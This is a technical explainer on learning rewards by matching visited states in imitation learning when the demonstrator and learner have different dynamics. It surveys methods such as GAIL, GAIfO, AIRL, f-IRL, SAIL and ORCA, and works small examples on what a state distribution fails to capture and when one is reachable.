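# Learning rewards by matching visited states when demonstrator and learner have different dynamics

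## Background: learning from observed states in a different environment

In imitation learning, an artificial agent (the learner) learns a behaviour from recordings of another agent (the demonstrator), without a hand-written measure of success. Most methods assume that both agents act in the same environment and that the recordings include every action. State matching uses only the recorded states, and researchers have also applied it when the learner's environment differs from the demonstrator's, so that the same action may lead to a different state. An algorithm compares the states that the two agents visit and turns the difference into a training signal. Sometimes this signal is kept as a reward function that can be used to train other agents later, and sometimes training produces only the learner's behaviour.

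*Learning from Observation*, a survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), uses "learning from observation" to mean any imitation without recorded actions. This is also called "state-only imitation learning".

### Decision processes and visitation distributions

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, and the dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. For a simulated walking robot, the state lists the positions and velocities of its body and joints, and an action is a set of joint torques. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

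The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards, r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy π with the highest expected return, written J(π, r).

A policy and the dynamics together determine how often an agent visits each state. Three distributions describe this:

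- State distribution: ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)
- State–action distribution: ρ(s,a) = ρ(s) π(a|s)
- State-transition distribution: ρ(s,s') = Σₐ ρ(s,a) P(s'|s,a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1. Some papers leave it out, which changes nothing of substance.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, with a doorway at the side of square 4. The robot starts on square 0, moves two squares per step, and waits once it reaches the doorway. With γ = 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the numbers round, ρ(s) is 0.5 on square 0, 0.25 on squares 2 and 4, and 0 on squares 1 and 3. The state-transition distribution puts 0.5 on the step from 0 to 2, 0.25 on the step from 2 to 4, and 0.25 on waiting at 4.

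The expected return depends on the policy only through these shares, since J(π, r) = Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ). If the reward depends only on the state, ρ(s) is enough to determine the return. The basic argument for matching states is therefore that a learner with the same state distribution as the demonstrator earns the same return under every state-only reward, even if it takes different actions.

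### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. The problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and many less trivial rewards also fit the same recordings. Several different policies may fit them too. Maximum-entropy IRL deals with the ambiguity among policies by preferring the most random policy that is consistent with the data. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state the problem with costs. With rewards in their place it reads:

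maximise over r:  J(demonstrator, r) − max over π [ J(π, r) + H(π) ]

H(π) is the discounted entropy of the policy, which measures how random its actions are. The inner maximum is the best score any policy can get under a candidate reward. The outer search looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of that score.

There is an equivalent form that shows more clearly where the dynamics come in. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat IRL as maximum likelihood. A trajectory τ, meaning one full run of states and actions, has probability

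p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) exp(γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ))

and the algorithm picks the r that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. P sits inside the formula, so the fitted reward explains what the demonstrator did given what the demonstrator could do. Suppose the corridor robot has a fixed stride of two squares. An analyst who fitted its reward under dynamics that also allowed single-square steps would find it avoiding square 1, and could mistake a mechanical limit for a preference.

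### Adversarial imitation, with and without actions

Classical IRL is expensive because each candidate reward needs its own round of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon found a way around this. They proved that running IRL and then training a policy on the result amounts to matching distributions: with no penalty on the shape of the cost function, the final policy has exactly the demonstrator's ρ(s,a). One can therefore aim at the match directly. Their algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), does so with a discriminator D(s,a), a network that estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the demonstrator. The objective is

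min over π, max over D:  𝔼ᴱ[log D(s,a)] + 𝔼ᴸ[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

where 𝔼ᴱ averages over the demonstrator's data (E for "expert", the papers' usual word), 𝔼ᴸ averages over the learner's, and λ sets the weight of the entropy. Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, so in their paper a high D marks learner data.

Training repeats three steps. The learner runs its current policy and collects trajectories. The discriminator takes a gradient step towards distinguishing these trajectories from the demonstrations. The policy then takes a reinforcement-learning step with the discriminator's output as its reward. Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks. On the tasks with more complex bodies, the learner almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance, even from few recordings. However, GAIL used about as much interaction with the environment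 as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrator.

For any fixed learner, the best discriminator is D = ρᴱ / (ρᴱ + ρᴸ), the demonstrator's share of the summed densities at each point, so log D − log(1 − D) equals log ρᴱ − log ρᴸ. A learner with this log-ratio as its reward gets more reward where the demonstrator visits more often than it does. Burnwal and colleagues present GAIL in this form and say that it minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(learner‖demonstrator). Ho and Ermon's derivation instead gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a different measure of the gap between two distributions. The choice of divergence has little effect when the learner can match the demonstrator exactly, and more when it cannot.

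Nothing in this scheme requires actions. One can train a discriminator D(s) on states alone and keep the rest:

min over π, max over D:  𝔼ᴱ[log D(s)] + 𝔼ᴸ[log(1 − D(s))]

*Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) derives a state-only discriminator of this kind from the same matching argument. *BRAXLINES* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021), a software toolkit for simulated robots, offers this discriminator with either log D(s) or the log-ratio as the reward. Users can also specify a target distribution by hand instead of using a demonstrator.

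The alternative is to compare pairs of consecutive states. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) introduced this version, GAIfO, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, using a discriminator D(s,s'). They reasoned that an imitator should have the same effects on the environment as the demonstrator but need not take the same actions. They proved a counterpart of Ho and Ermon's result for ρ(s,s'). They also objected to matching single states, because a state distribution does not determine the demonstrator's policy and a learner may fail on cyclic tasks.

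When the demonstrator and learner have different bodies, the learner may be unable to reproduce some of the demonstrator's pairs of states. *AMP* (2021), a method for animating physically simulated characters from motion clips, uses the GAIfO objective with human actors as demonstrators. Some of the actors' movements are physically impossible for the simulated character to reproduce exactly. The discriminator was still an effective training signal for a wide range of movements. The method can therefore be useful even when exact matching is impossible, but the proofs about exact matching don't describe what it does in that case.

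### Why copied actions mislead

*State Alignment-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case in which a slow robot has to get through a maze by imitating a fast one. In the corridor above, the fast robot's recorded actions are "forward, forward, turn into the doorway". If a slow robot that covers one square per step replays these actions, it turns on square 2 and faces a wall. The recorded squares 0, 2 and 4 are still useful, because they show the route and the slow robot can visit all of them.

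The slow robot cannot visit the squares in the same proportions as the fast one. At γ = 0.5, the slow robot's best run puts 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625 on the five squares. The fast robot has 0.25 on the last square, the doorway, which is four times the most the slow one can manage. At a more typical γ = 0.99, the fast robot has 98 per cent there and the slow one 96 per cent, because both spend nearly all of the discounted time waiting at the doorway. The size of the mismatch therefore depends on the discount factor as well as on the robots.

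Matching state transitions is a stricter requirement than matching single states. The slow robot cannot make the fast robot's steps from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, and the only transition they share is waiting at the doorway. A discriminator on state pairs could therefore tell the robots apart almost perfectly along the whole corridor, however well the slow robot drove. Liu and colleagues chose to match single states because this weaker constraint gives a learner with different dynamics more freedom.

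Imitating states without actions can still fail when the dynamics differ. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk under normal gravity. The trained policy did badly when they ran it unchanged under half gravity. They then used GAIL to train a new policy from the recorded states alone. It did well under normal gravity but failed under half gravity.

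Copying actions sometimes works even when the dynamics differ. Liu and colleagues made six test cases by changing the weight or limb lengths of two simulated bodies, an ant and a swimmer. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, produced reasonable but inefficient movement in four of them. It failed to move the heavier ant and the ant with altered legs, where the copied actions led to dangerous states.

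### Two settings that share a name

"Imitation under different dynamics" covers two distinct problems.

In setting A, an algorithm learns a reward in the demonstrator's own dynamics, and a fresh policy later trains on that reward in an environment with new dynamics. An exact match to the demonstrator's visited states is possible in principle during the first stage, since the demonstrator's own policy achieves it. The risk comes at the second stage, because a reward that reproduces the demonstrated behaviour perfectly in the old environment can still lead to different behaviour in the new one.

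In setting B, the learner acts in its own dynamics from the start and tries to match the demonstrator's states there, so no reward has to transfer between environments. However, the learner may have no policy that can produce the demonstrated state distribution. The outcome then depends on which imperfect match the objective ranks best.

The main methods for setting A represent the reward separately. Fu and colleagues developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which structures the discriminator so that a reward can be extracted from it. For transfer, they make this reward depend only on the state. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, adjust a state-only reward by gradient descent until the resulting policy's state distribution fits the demonstrator's. They then use the learned reward to train a new policy for an ant with two disabled legs.

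Methods for setting B are more varied. Gangwani and Peng's indirect imitation learning (I2L) stores the learner's trajectories that most resemble the demonstrator's and imitates those. Liu and colleagues' state-alignment method (SAIL) predicts a next state to aim for and adds a reward based on the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one distribution's mass must move to become the other. Burnwal and colleagues describe two further approaches. One trains an intermediate policy in the learner's environment as a stand-in demonstrator, and the other gives less weight to demonstrations that the learner cannot follow.

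GAIL and GAIfO were designed for a demonstrator and learner that share an environment, not for either of these settings. Later papers use them in setting B mostly as baselines.

| Method | Setting | What it compares | Reusable reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL (Ho and Ermon) | Same dynamics | State–action pairs | No |
| GAIfO (Torabi and colleagues) | Same dynamics | State transitions | No |
| AIRL (Fu and colleagues) | A | State–action data | Yes; state-only form for new dynamics |
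| f-IRL (Ni and colleagues) | A | States | Yes |
| I2L (Gangwani and Peng) | B | States, then the learner's own state–action pairs | No |
| SAIL (Liu and colleagues) | B | States, with next-state guidance | No |

The last column follows from how each method trains. Fu and colleagues note that once GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere because it can no longer tell the two agents apart. The log-ratio reward is then zero in every state, so a new policy would learn nothing from it. Ni and colleagues call a reward "stationary" only if it is fixed and a policy can learn to match the demonstrator by training on it from scratch. I2L learns something close to an advantage function, which scores how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. This score depends on where actions lead, so it is tied to the environment in which it was learned. SAIL retrains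 its scoring function throughout to guide the current learner.

The literature sometimes conflates the two problems. Liu and colleagues describe AIRL as a method for agents with different dynamics and use it as a baseline in setting B. But Fu and colleagues' transfer experiments belong to setting A, where reward learning finishes before the dynamics change. A poor score for AIRL in one setting is therefore weak evidence about its performance in the other.

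### The field and its shared assumptions

Burnwal and colleagues sort demonstrators into three kinds: agents identical to the learner, agents with different dynamics, and agents with different bodies and therefore different state spaces. They also divide the algorithms into four families, according to whether the learner predicts actions from recorded states, pursues goals picked from the demonstration, maximises a fixed similarity score, or matches distributions. Most methods in the table belong to the distribution-matching family.

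Burnwal and colleagues mark only three of the 29 algorithms in their survey's catalogue as able to handle a demonstrator with different dynamics. The true count is somewhat higher, because the catalogue lists SAIL without that mark although it was designed for this case. Burnwal and colleagues also criticise most studies for measuring success by the learner's return on the task, since a learner can earn a return similar to the demonstrator's while behaving quite differently.

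Research continues in both settings. In setting A, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect demonstrations under several different dynamics and choose which to sample next to reduce uncertainty about the reward. In setting B, *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a test in which the demonstrator is a simulated cheetah with a half-length torso. The new method did better than several earlier ones in this test.

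Nearly all of this work assumes that the two agents share a state space, a start distribution and a task. Without a common state space, ρᴱ(s) and ρᴸ(s) are distributions over different sets of states, and an algorithm must first learn a mapping between them. If the start distributions differ, the agents' state distributions differ before either agent acts, and no policy can remove that initial difference. The agents' actions may differ more freely. For example, Liu and colleagues had a point mass and an ant imitate each other in a maze.

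The shared-task assumption means that one reward function describes success for both agents, but the best states to visit may still differ between them. If the maze has a long, open route and a short, winding one, the fast robot may do best on the open route and the slow robot on the winding one. A slow robot that matched the demonstrated states as closely as it could would then take the route that is worse for it.

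## What a state distribution records and what it leaves out

A matching algorithm can compare the demonstrator's and learner's state–action pairs, state transitions or individual states. When both agents have the same dynamics, comparing state–action pairs is the strictest option and comparing individual states is the loosest. When their dynamics differ, this order no longer holds, and what the learner must do to match the demonstrator under each comparison also changes.

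### Three quantities to match

State–action pairs carry the most detail about a policy. Burnwal and colleagues restate the standard result that only one policy, π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / ρ(s), can produce a given state–action distribution ρ(s,a). A learner that matches ρ(s,a) therefore copies the demonstrator's choice of action in every state it visits.

The distribution over state transitions determines less about the actions but still determines the state distribution. Summing ρ(s,s') over all next states s' gives ρ(s), so two agents that match on transitions also match on states. The reverse does not hold. Burnwal and colleagues describe a demonstrator that circles clockwise and a learner that circles anticlockwise. If both start at a random point on the circle, their state distributions are identical, yet they have no transition in common. With a fixed start, the state distributions differ only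 slightly. On a ring of four squares at γ = 0.99, they differ by half a percentage point on two of the squares and agree on the others.

The KL divergence between the transition distributions shows exactly what state matching drops:

KL(ρᴸ(s,s')‖ρᴱ(s,s')) = KL(ρᴸ(s)‖ρᴱ(s)) + 𝔼ᴸ[ KL(ρᴸ(s'|s)‖ρᴱ(s'|s)) ]

The last term measures how differently the agents move on from the same state. A state-matching objective contains only the term before it.

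Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, found the corresponding gap between transitions and state–action pairs. They proved that, for agents with the same dynamics,

KL(ρᴸ(s,a)‖ρᴱ(s,a)) = KL(ρᴸ(s,s')‖ρᴱ(s,s')) + KL(ρᴸ(a|s,s')‖ρᴱ(a|s,s'))

The last term compares the actions that the agents use to make the same transition. It is zero if only one action can produce each transition. It can be large for a robotic hand with redundant joints, where many combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

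This equation does not hold when the dynamics differ. The left-hand side then needs another term for the difference between Pᴸ(s'|s,a) and Pᴱ(s'|s,a), and matching state–action pairs no longer guarantees matching transitions.

| Matched quantity | What an exact match fixes | What a learner with other dynamics must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| State–action pairs | The policy in every visited state | Visit the same states equally often while taking the same actions |
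| State transitions | The states, and the chances of each next state | Make every step that the demonstrator made, by any action |
| States | The return under every state-only reward | Visit the same states equally often, by any steps |

The learner often cannot achieve the match in the middle row, as the slow robot in the corridor could not. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) calls this the feasibility problem. A learner that can only turn anticlockwise makes none of the clockwise demonstrator's transitions, but it can match the states exactly. That may be enough for a robot that patrols a loop, but on a one-way road the learner would be driving against traffic. The state distribution does not distinguish the two cases.

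### Speed

In the corridor example, the two robots' state distributions differed because the corridor had an end, which the fast robot reached sooner. A cyclic movement has no end, so the difference can nearly disappear. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstrator that completes 100 cycles in the time a learner takes to complete 10, and note that the two state distributions would still roughly align.

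Suppose a cycle has ten phases and a run lasts 1,000 steps. The demonstrator enters a new phase at every step, while the learner stays in each phase for ten steps. Both spend a tenth of the run in each phase. Discounting makes the two distributions differ a little, because it gives more weight to the start of the run. At γ = 0.99, the learner spends 15 per cent of its discounted time in the first phase and 6 per cent in the last, compared with 10.5 and 9.6 per cent for the demonstrator. The transitions differ much more, because the learner stays in the same phase on nine-tenths of its steps and the demonstrator never does.

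A state-matching objective therefore barely penalises a learner for doing a cyclic task slowly. This is useful if the learner's motors can't go any faster, but if they can, the objective provides little incentive to speed up.

However, the example only works if the state omits velocity. The states of simulated robots usually include body and joint velocities, so fast and slow cycles pass through different states, as do clockwise and anticlockwise circuits. Including velocities also makes state matching somewhat less tolerant of different dynamics, because a learner that cannot move as fast as the demonstrator cannot reach the same states. The choice of state variables therefore determines how closely the learner has to follow the demonstrator.

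*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods based on the Wasserstein distance and its relatives, reports Chang and colleagues' view that whether matching states is enough depends on the state representation and the dynamics. Their method, OOPS, matches transitions. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) compared it with earlier methods on five simulated bodies, with the same dynamics for demonstrator and learner. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OOPS learned from a single demonstration and reached 105 per cent of the demonstrator's return, while a state-only version of an older method, PWIL, reached 1 per cent.

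The other results weaken this apparently strong evidence against matching single states. f-IRL also matches only states, and it reached 63 per cent on the same task. A transition-matching version of SIL, another older method, ended with a negative return. PWIL itself reached 91 per cent on Hopper, a one-legged body. These methods also differ in how they compute rewards and train policies, so much of the gap on HalfCheetah probably doesn't come from the choice between states and transitions.

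### Order

A state distribution also doesn't record the order of states, so two runs that visit the same states in different orders can have the same distribution. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem as treating a run as a "bag of states".

In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example on a small grid where the demonstrator can cross several cells in one step and the learner only one. The demonstrator visits a series of subgoals clockwise. A common transport-based reward pairs the learner's frames with the demonstration's frames to minimize the total distance between them, then penalizes each learner frame by its distance from the frames it is paired with. The pairing doesn't depend on time, so a learner that visits the subgoals in reverse earns the same reward as one that visits them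 in the correct order.

Exact transition matching would prevent this if both agents choose their actions from the current state alone, because the start distribution and the probabilities of each next state then determine how likely every sequence of states is. But the slow learner in this example cannot make the demonstrator's long steps. Matching transitions is also not enough when the right next step depends on what has already happened. Suppose a robot must touch A, then B, then A again, then C. A learner that picked B or C with equal probability whenever it stood at A would make each of the demonstrated transitions once per run on average, but half of its runs would skip B.

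Several methods take order into account by restricting which frames can be matched. TemporalOT matches only frames with nearby time indices, which works when both agents move at about the same pace. Huey and colleagues show that when the paces differ, it can favor a slow learner that never reaches the later subgoals. Dynamic time warping, an older technique, lets the pace vary as long as the matches stay in order. A learner can exploit it by staying at an intermediate subgoal until the last few frames.

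Their own reward, ORCA, measures how well the learner has covered the demonstration's frames in the right order. Let Pⱼ(t) be a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the learner at time t resembles frame j. With C₀ = 1, the coverage of the first j frames by time t is

Cⱼ(t) = the largest value of Cⱼ₋₁(i) × Pⱼ(i) over all times i up to t

and the reward at time t is Cₙ₋₁(t) × Pₙ(t), where n is the last frame. The product means that frame j earns little credit until the learner has covered the frames before it, and the maximum preserves credit that the learner has already earned. Suppose that the demonstration shows A, B and C, and that P is 1 at the right place and 0.1 elsewhere. A learner that visits A, B, C earns 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on its three steps. The reverse order earns 0.01 each time. Both runs would match the demonstrated states perfectly.

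Huey and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm. They kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. ORCA averaged 0.50 of the demonstrator's return, against 0.11 for TemporalOT, 0.04 for transport without time limits and 0.01 for dynamic time warping. The arm was the same throughout, so the test covers timing, not dynamics in general.

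Their tests on a simulated humanoid come closer to a real mismatch in dynamics. The demonstrations were ten frames interpolated between a starting pose and a goal pose, and the unstable body could not follow them at an even pace. ORCA scored 43.3 on average and TemporalOT scored 6.55. ORCA's score rose to 62.9 without its usual warm-up stage, which trains on TemporalOT's reward.

*FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) preserves order only over short stretches. It compares a brief window of the learner's transitions with several segments drawn at random from the demonstration, and gives most weight to the segments that fit best. A single random segment may come from the wrong part of a stride or be out of the learner's reach. One check started with a segment half a stride out of phase and added seven random alternatives. The best-fitting segment was in a compatible phase in 46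 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the body. The weighting doesn't guarantee that the learner follows the demonstration correctly from start to finish.

### Alternation between two states

Liu and colleagues' appendix contains an environment with two states, s₁ and s₂, in which state rewards fail completely. In each state, the agent can stay or cross to the other. The demonstrator always crosses.

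They use this example against AIRL, whose reward has the form f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). Here g is the state reward that AIRL aims to recover, and h is a correction that improves the fit during training. Grouping the terms by state gives f(s,s') = φ(s) + ψ(s'). If alternating is to be the only optimal behaviour, crossing must earn more than staying in both states:

- From s₁: φ₁ + ψ₂ > φ₁ + ψ₁, so ψ₂ > ψ₁
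- From s₂: φ₂ + ψ₁ > φ₂ + ψ₂, so ψ₁ > ψ₂

These requirements contradict each other. Liu and colleagues compare only immediate rewards here, but the contradiction remains when later rewards are counted. Counting them adds γV(s') to each side, where V(s') is the best return obtainable from the next state onwards. V(s') also depends only on s', so ψ₂ + γV₂ would have to be both larger and smaller than ψ₁ + γV₁.

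Any reward defined on single states has the same problem as AIRL, including the one that f-IRL learns. If s₁ has a higher reward than s₂, the best policy is to go to s₁ and stay there. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal.

The state distribution is no more informative. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to start in either state. The demonstrator then spends half its time in each. So does an agent that tosses a coin at every step, and so does one that never moves. Their transitions are quite different:

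| Policy | State distribution (s₁, s₂) | Share of steps that cross |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never move | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Maximum-entropy IRL breaks ties in favour of the most random policy, so with equal state rewards it would select the coin toss. The learner would then match the demonstrator's state distribution exactly without learning to alternate.

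AIRL's transfer theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, so it does not cover this example, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They say that SAIL can solve it, but SAIL does so through its next-state guidance. Its Wasserstein reward also scores single states and would not help on its own.

They also suggest that walking and running tasks such as HalfCheetah are extended versions of the same graph. This seems too strong, because the state in those tasks includes velocity, so a state reward can favor running over standing still by rewarding forward speed. Likewise, a state reward can favor crossing in the small environment if the state also includes the agent's previous position.

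### Costs that depend on actions

Many tasks also have penalties that depend on the action, which the guarantee for state-only rewards does not cover. Yang and colleagues give manipulation, locomotion and video games as examples. An arm with opposing muscles can hold a pose with both muscles relaxed or both tense, and it uses more energy when they are tense even though the state is the same.

Recorded actions would settle this if the agents had the same dynamics. When the dynamics differ, the demonstrator's effort is weak evidence of the minimum effort the learner needs, because a heavier robot needs more force for the same movement. Yang and colleagues address the problem by adding a bonus for varied actions and states, which shrinks an upper bound on the gap between transition matching and state–action matching, but their proof assumes shared dynamics. If the designer knows how much to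 penalize each action, for example by the energy it uses, it is simpler to subtract that penalty from the learned reward. If the penalty is unknown, it may not be possible to infer it from states alone.

### What extra constraints can restore

A possible reply to all these objections is that matching has to be loose to tolerate different dynamics. Liu and colleagues take this view. They accept that their global constraint on states would not by itself make the learner follow the demonstration, so they add next-state guidance.

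One experiment tested the Wasserstein reward and next-state guidance, separately and together, on HalfCheetah and a humanoid, with 20 demonstrations and no change of dynamics. The combination did best and the Wasserstein reward alone did worst. Guidance alone came second, but on the humanoid it gradually failed when the learner strayed far from the demonstrated states. In this test, then, most of the behaviour came from the guidance, and the state reward was useful mainly for bringing the learner back to those states.

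Added constraints reduce the tolerance for different dynamics, some more than others. Next-state guidance assumes that the learner can move towards the state the demonstrator would enter next. ORCA requires less, because a slow learner can take any amount of time between subgoals, but Huey and colleagues say it fails if the demonstration contains a subgoal the learner can never reach. A designer who knows the task can choose among these constraints. For example, assembly work needs the right order but perhaps not the right speed, while a running gait needs both.

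### The ceiling on a more capable learner

More constraints are no help when copying the demonstrator's states is itself the mistake. Suppose that a wall stands between the start and the goal. The demonstrator cannot jump, so it walks around the wall in six steps and then waits at the goal. The learner can walk just as well, but it can also jump the wall in one step. At γ = 0.9 their state distributions are:

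| Route | Start | Squares around the wall | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Jump | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

If the task is to reach the goal quickly, jumping is clearly better than walking. State matching still scores the walk higher, because the walk reproduces the demonstrated distribution exactly. The learner is capable of this exact match, so a better algorithm would only find it more reliably. Matching transitions or the order of states would also penalise the jump.

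*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot does not observe. The robot learns to make the same detour even when nothing is in the way.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word "ceiling" for the limit that poor demonstrations place on an imitator. When the demonstrator and learner have different dynamics, the learner can face a ceiling even if the demonstrator does as well as its body allows. Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle avoid this. Suppose a demonstrator that cannot jump walks around a wall to reach a goal. A reward given only at the goal is consistent with that detour, and a learner that can jump would go over the wall if trained on that reward. But a function that also rewards visiting the squares around the wall could fit the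 same recordings.

Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that imitation places an upper bound on performance. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with two blocks of lava, one of which sits in a different row in each environment. The goal and the rewards stay the same, but a state on the best route in one environment may be off it in another. Their method therefore maximises the environment's own reward and uses state matching only to keep the learner within a set distance of the demonstrated states. A loose enough constraint would let the learner jump the wall. However, the method needs a reward from the environment, and people usually turn to imitation because they don't have one.

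## Which state distributions the learner can reach

A learner can match a demonstrated state distribution only if some policy produces that distribution in the learner's environment. Whether such a policy exists depends on the learner's dynamics, the start distribution and the discount factor, not on the algorithm or divergence. A short calculation is enough to check this in a small environment with known dynamics. For larger environments, researchers have looked for conditions under which two environments are similar enough for state matching to work.

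### The flow equations

An agent is in a state either because it started there or because it has just moved there. In discounted shares of time, this gives one equation for each state s':

ρ(s') = (1 − γ) ρ₀(s') + γ Σ ρ(s,a) Pᴸ(s'|s,a)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. ρ₀ is the start distribution, Pᴸ is the learner's dynamics, and ρ(s') is short for Σₐ ρ(s',a). These are the Bellman flow equations, and every policy's state–action distribution satisfies them.

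Conversely, the learner can reach any non-negative ρ(s,a) that solves the equations by choosing action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a) / ρ(s). The state distribution of this policy solves the same equations, which have only one solution for a fixed policy, so it must equal ρ(s). The solution is unique because the difference between two solutions would have to stay the same size after one step of movement and a multiplication by γ. Movement cannot enlarge the difference and the multiplication shrinks it, so it must be zero.

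To test a demonstrated distribution ρᴱ(s), one fixes the state shares and looks for non-negative numbers ρ(s,a) such that

- Σₐ ρ(s,a) = ρᴱ(s) for every state s
- Σ ρ(s,a) Pᴸ(s'|s,a) = [ρᴱ(s') − (1 − γ) ρ₀(s')] / γ for every state s'

The distribution is reachable exactly when such numbers exist. All the conditions are linear, so finding them is a linear program, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. An environment with 1,000 states and four actions gives 4,000 unknowns and 2,000 equations.

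Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) impose the flow equations as a constraint in *OMPO*, a method for reinforcement learning under changing dynamics, and assume that a solution exists. This is safe in their problem because the state shares are free to vary and any policy's own distribution is a solution. When the demonstrator's data fix the state shares, the equations may have no solution.

The test needs the learner's dynamics, which are usually unknown, and a finite list of states, which a robot with continuous positions and velocities does not have. It is also too strict for estimated distributions. If the environment is random, the visit counts from a few recordings will rarely satisfy the equations exactly, even when the two agents have the same dynamics. One would then look for the ρ(s,a) that violates the equations least.

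### A corridor of three squares

A corridor with three squares, A, B and C, is enough to show how a distribution can be unreachable. Both agents start on A, and γ = 0.9. The demonstrator jumps from A straight to C and stays there, so its shares of time on A, B and C are

ρᴱ = (0.1, 0, 0.9)

The learner can only stay where it is or move to an adjacent square. Under its fastest policy, it passes through B on the second time step, which gives the state distribution (0.1, 0.09, 0.81).

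The flow equation for C shows that no cleverer policy would help. The learner never starts on C and can enter it only from B or from C itself, so

ρ(C) ≤ 0.9 (ρ(B) + ρ(C))

With the demonstrator's shares, the left side is 0.9, but the right side is 0.9 × (0 + 0.9) = 0.81. The learner therefore cannot reach the demonstrated distribution, even though it can visit all three squares. To spend 90 per cent of its discounted time on C, it would have to arrive there one step earlier than its dynamics allow.

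Rearranging the inequality gives ρ(C) ≤ 9ρ(B). Starting on A adds a second condition, ρ(A) ≥ 0.1. The learner can reach exactly the distributions over A, B and C that satisfy both conditions. These form a triangle whose corners are the distributions produced by staying on A, going to B and staying there, and going to C as fast as possible, so every reachable distribution is a weighted average of these three.

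The reachable distributions form a convex set of this kind in any finite environment. A demonstrated distribution is therefore reachable exactly when, under every state-only reward, the learner's best policy gets at least as high a return as the demonstrator. If the distribution lies outside the set, some plane separates it from the set, and the plane's coefficients define a reward under which the learner's best return is lower than the demonstrator's. In the corridor, one such reward is 1 for each step spent on C. The demonstrator's return is then 9, and the learner's best is 8.1.

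The shortfall here is small and, as in the five-square corridor, shrinks as γ grows. At γ = 0.99, an exact match is still impossible, but the two distributions differ by about one percentage point on B and C instead of nine. A designer therefore can't tell from a failed reachability test whether the mismatch matters.

### States, transitions and distributions

Papers on this subject often call states "accessible" or transitions "infeasible" without asking whether the whole distribution is reachable. These are three separate questions:

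- A state is reachable if some policy visits it with positive probability.
- A transition from s to s' is feasible if some action in s leads to s' with positive probability.
- A distribution is reachable if a single policy produces all of its shares at once.

*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) gives an example that shows the difference between the first two. The demonstrator crosses a grid along the main diagonal, from the bottom-left square to the top-right. The learner can move only horizontally and vertically. It can still visit every square on the diagonal by passing through squares next to it, but it can't make any of the diagonal steps. Gangwani and colleagues use the example to argue against matching transitions, since a discriminator that can always tell the two agents apart gives the learner no useful guidance.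 Their method, AILO, instead trains an intermediate policy in the learner's environment.

Matching single states on this grid is easier, but an exact match is still impossible. The demonstrator leaves the first square at once. A learner that does the same must step onto a square beside the diagonal, which the demonstrator never visits, and a learner that waits spends too long on the first square. On a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9, where both agents wait in the last square, the demonstrator arrives there after four steps and spends 66 per cent of its discounted time there. A learner that zigzags along the diagonal arrives after eight steps and spends 43 per cent there, with 27 per cent on squares that the demonstrator never visits. The remaining 73 per cent is on squares that both agents visit, so a discriminator on single states could not separate the two agents perfectly.

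A learner can sometimes match the demonstrator's state distribution even when it cannot make the demonstrator's transitions. For example, two agents that circle in opposite directions from a random starting point share no transitions, yet their state distributions are identical.

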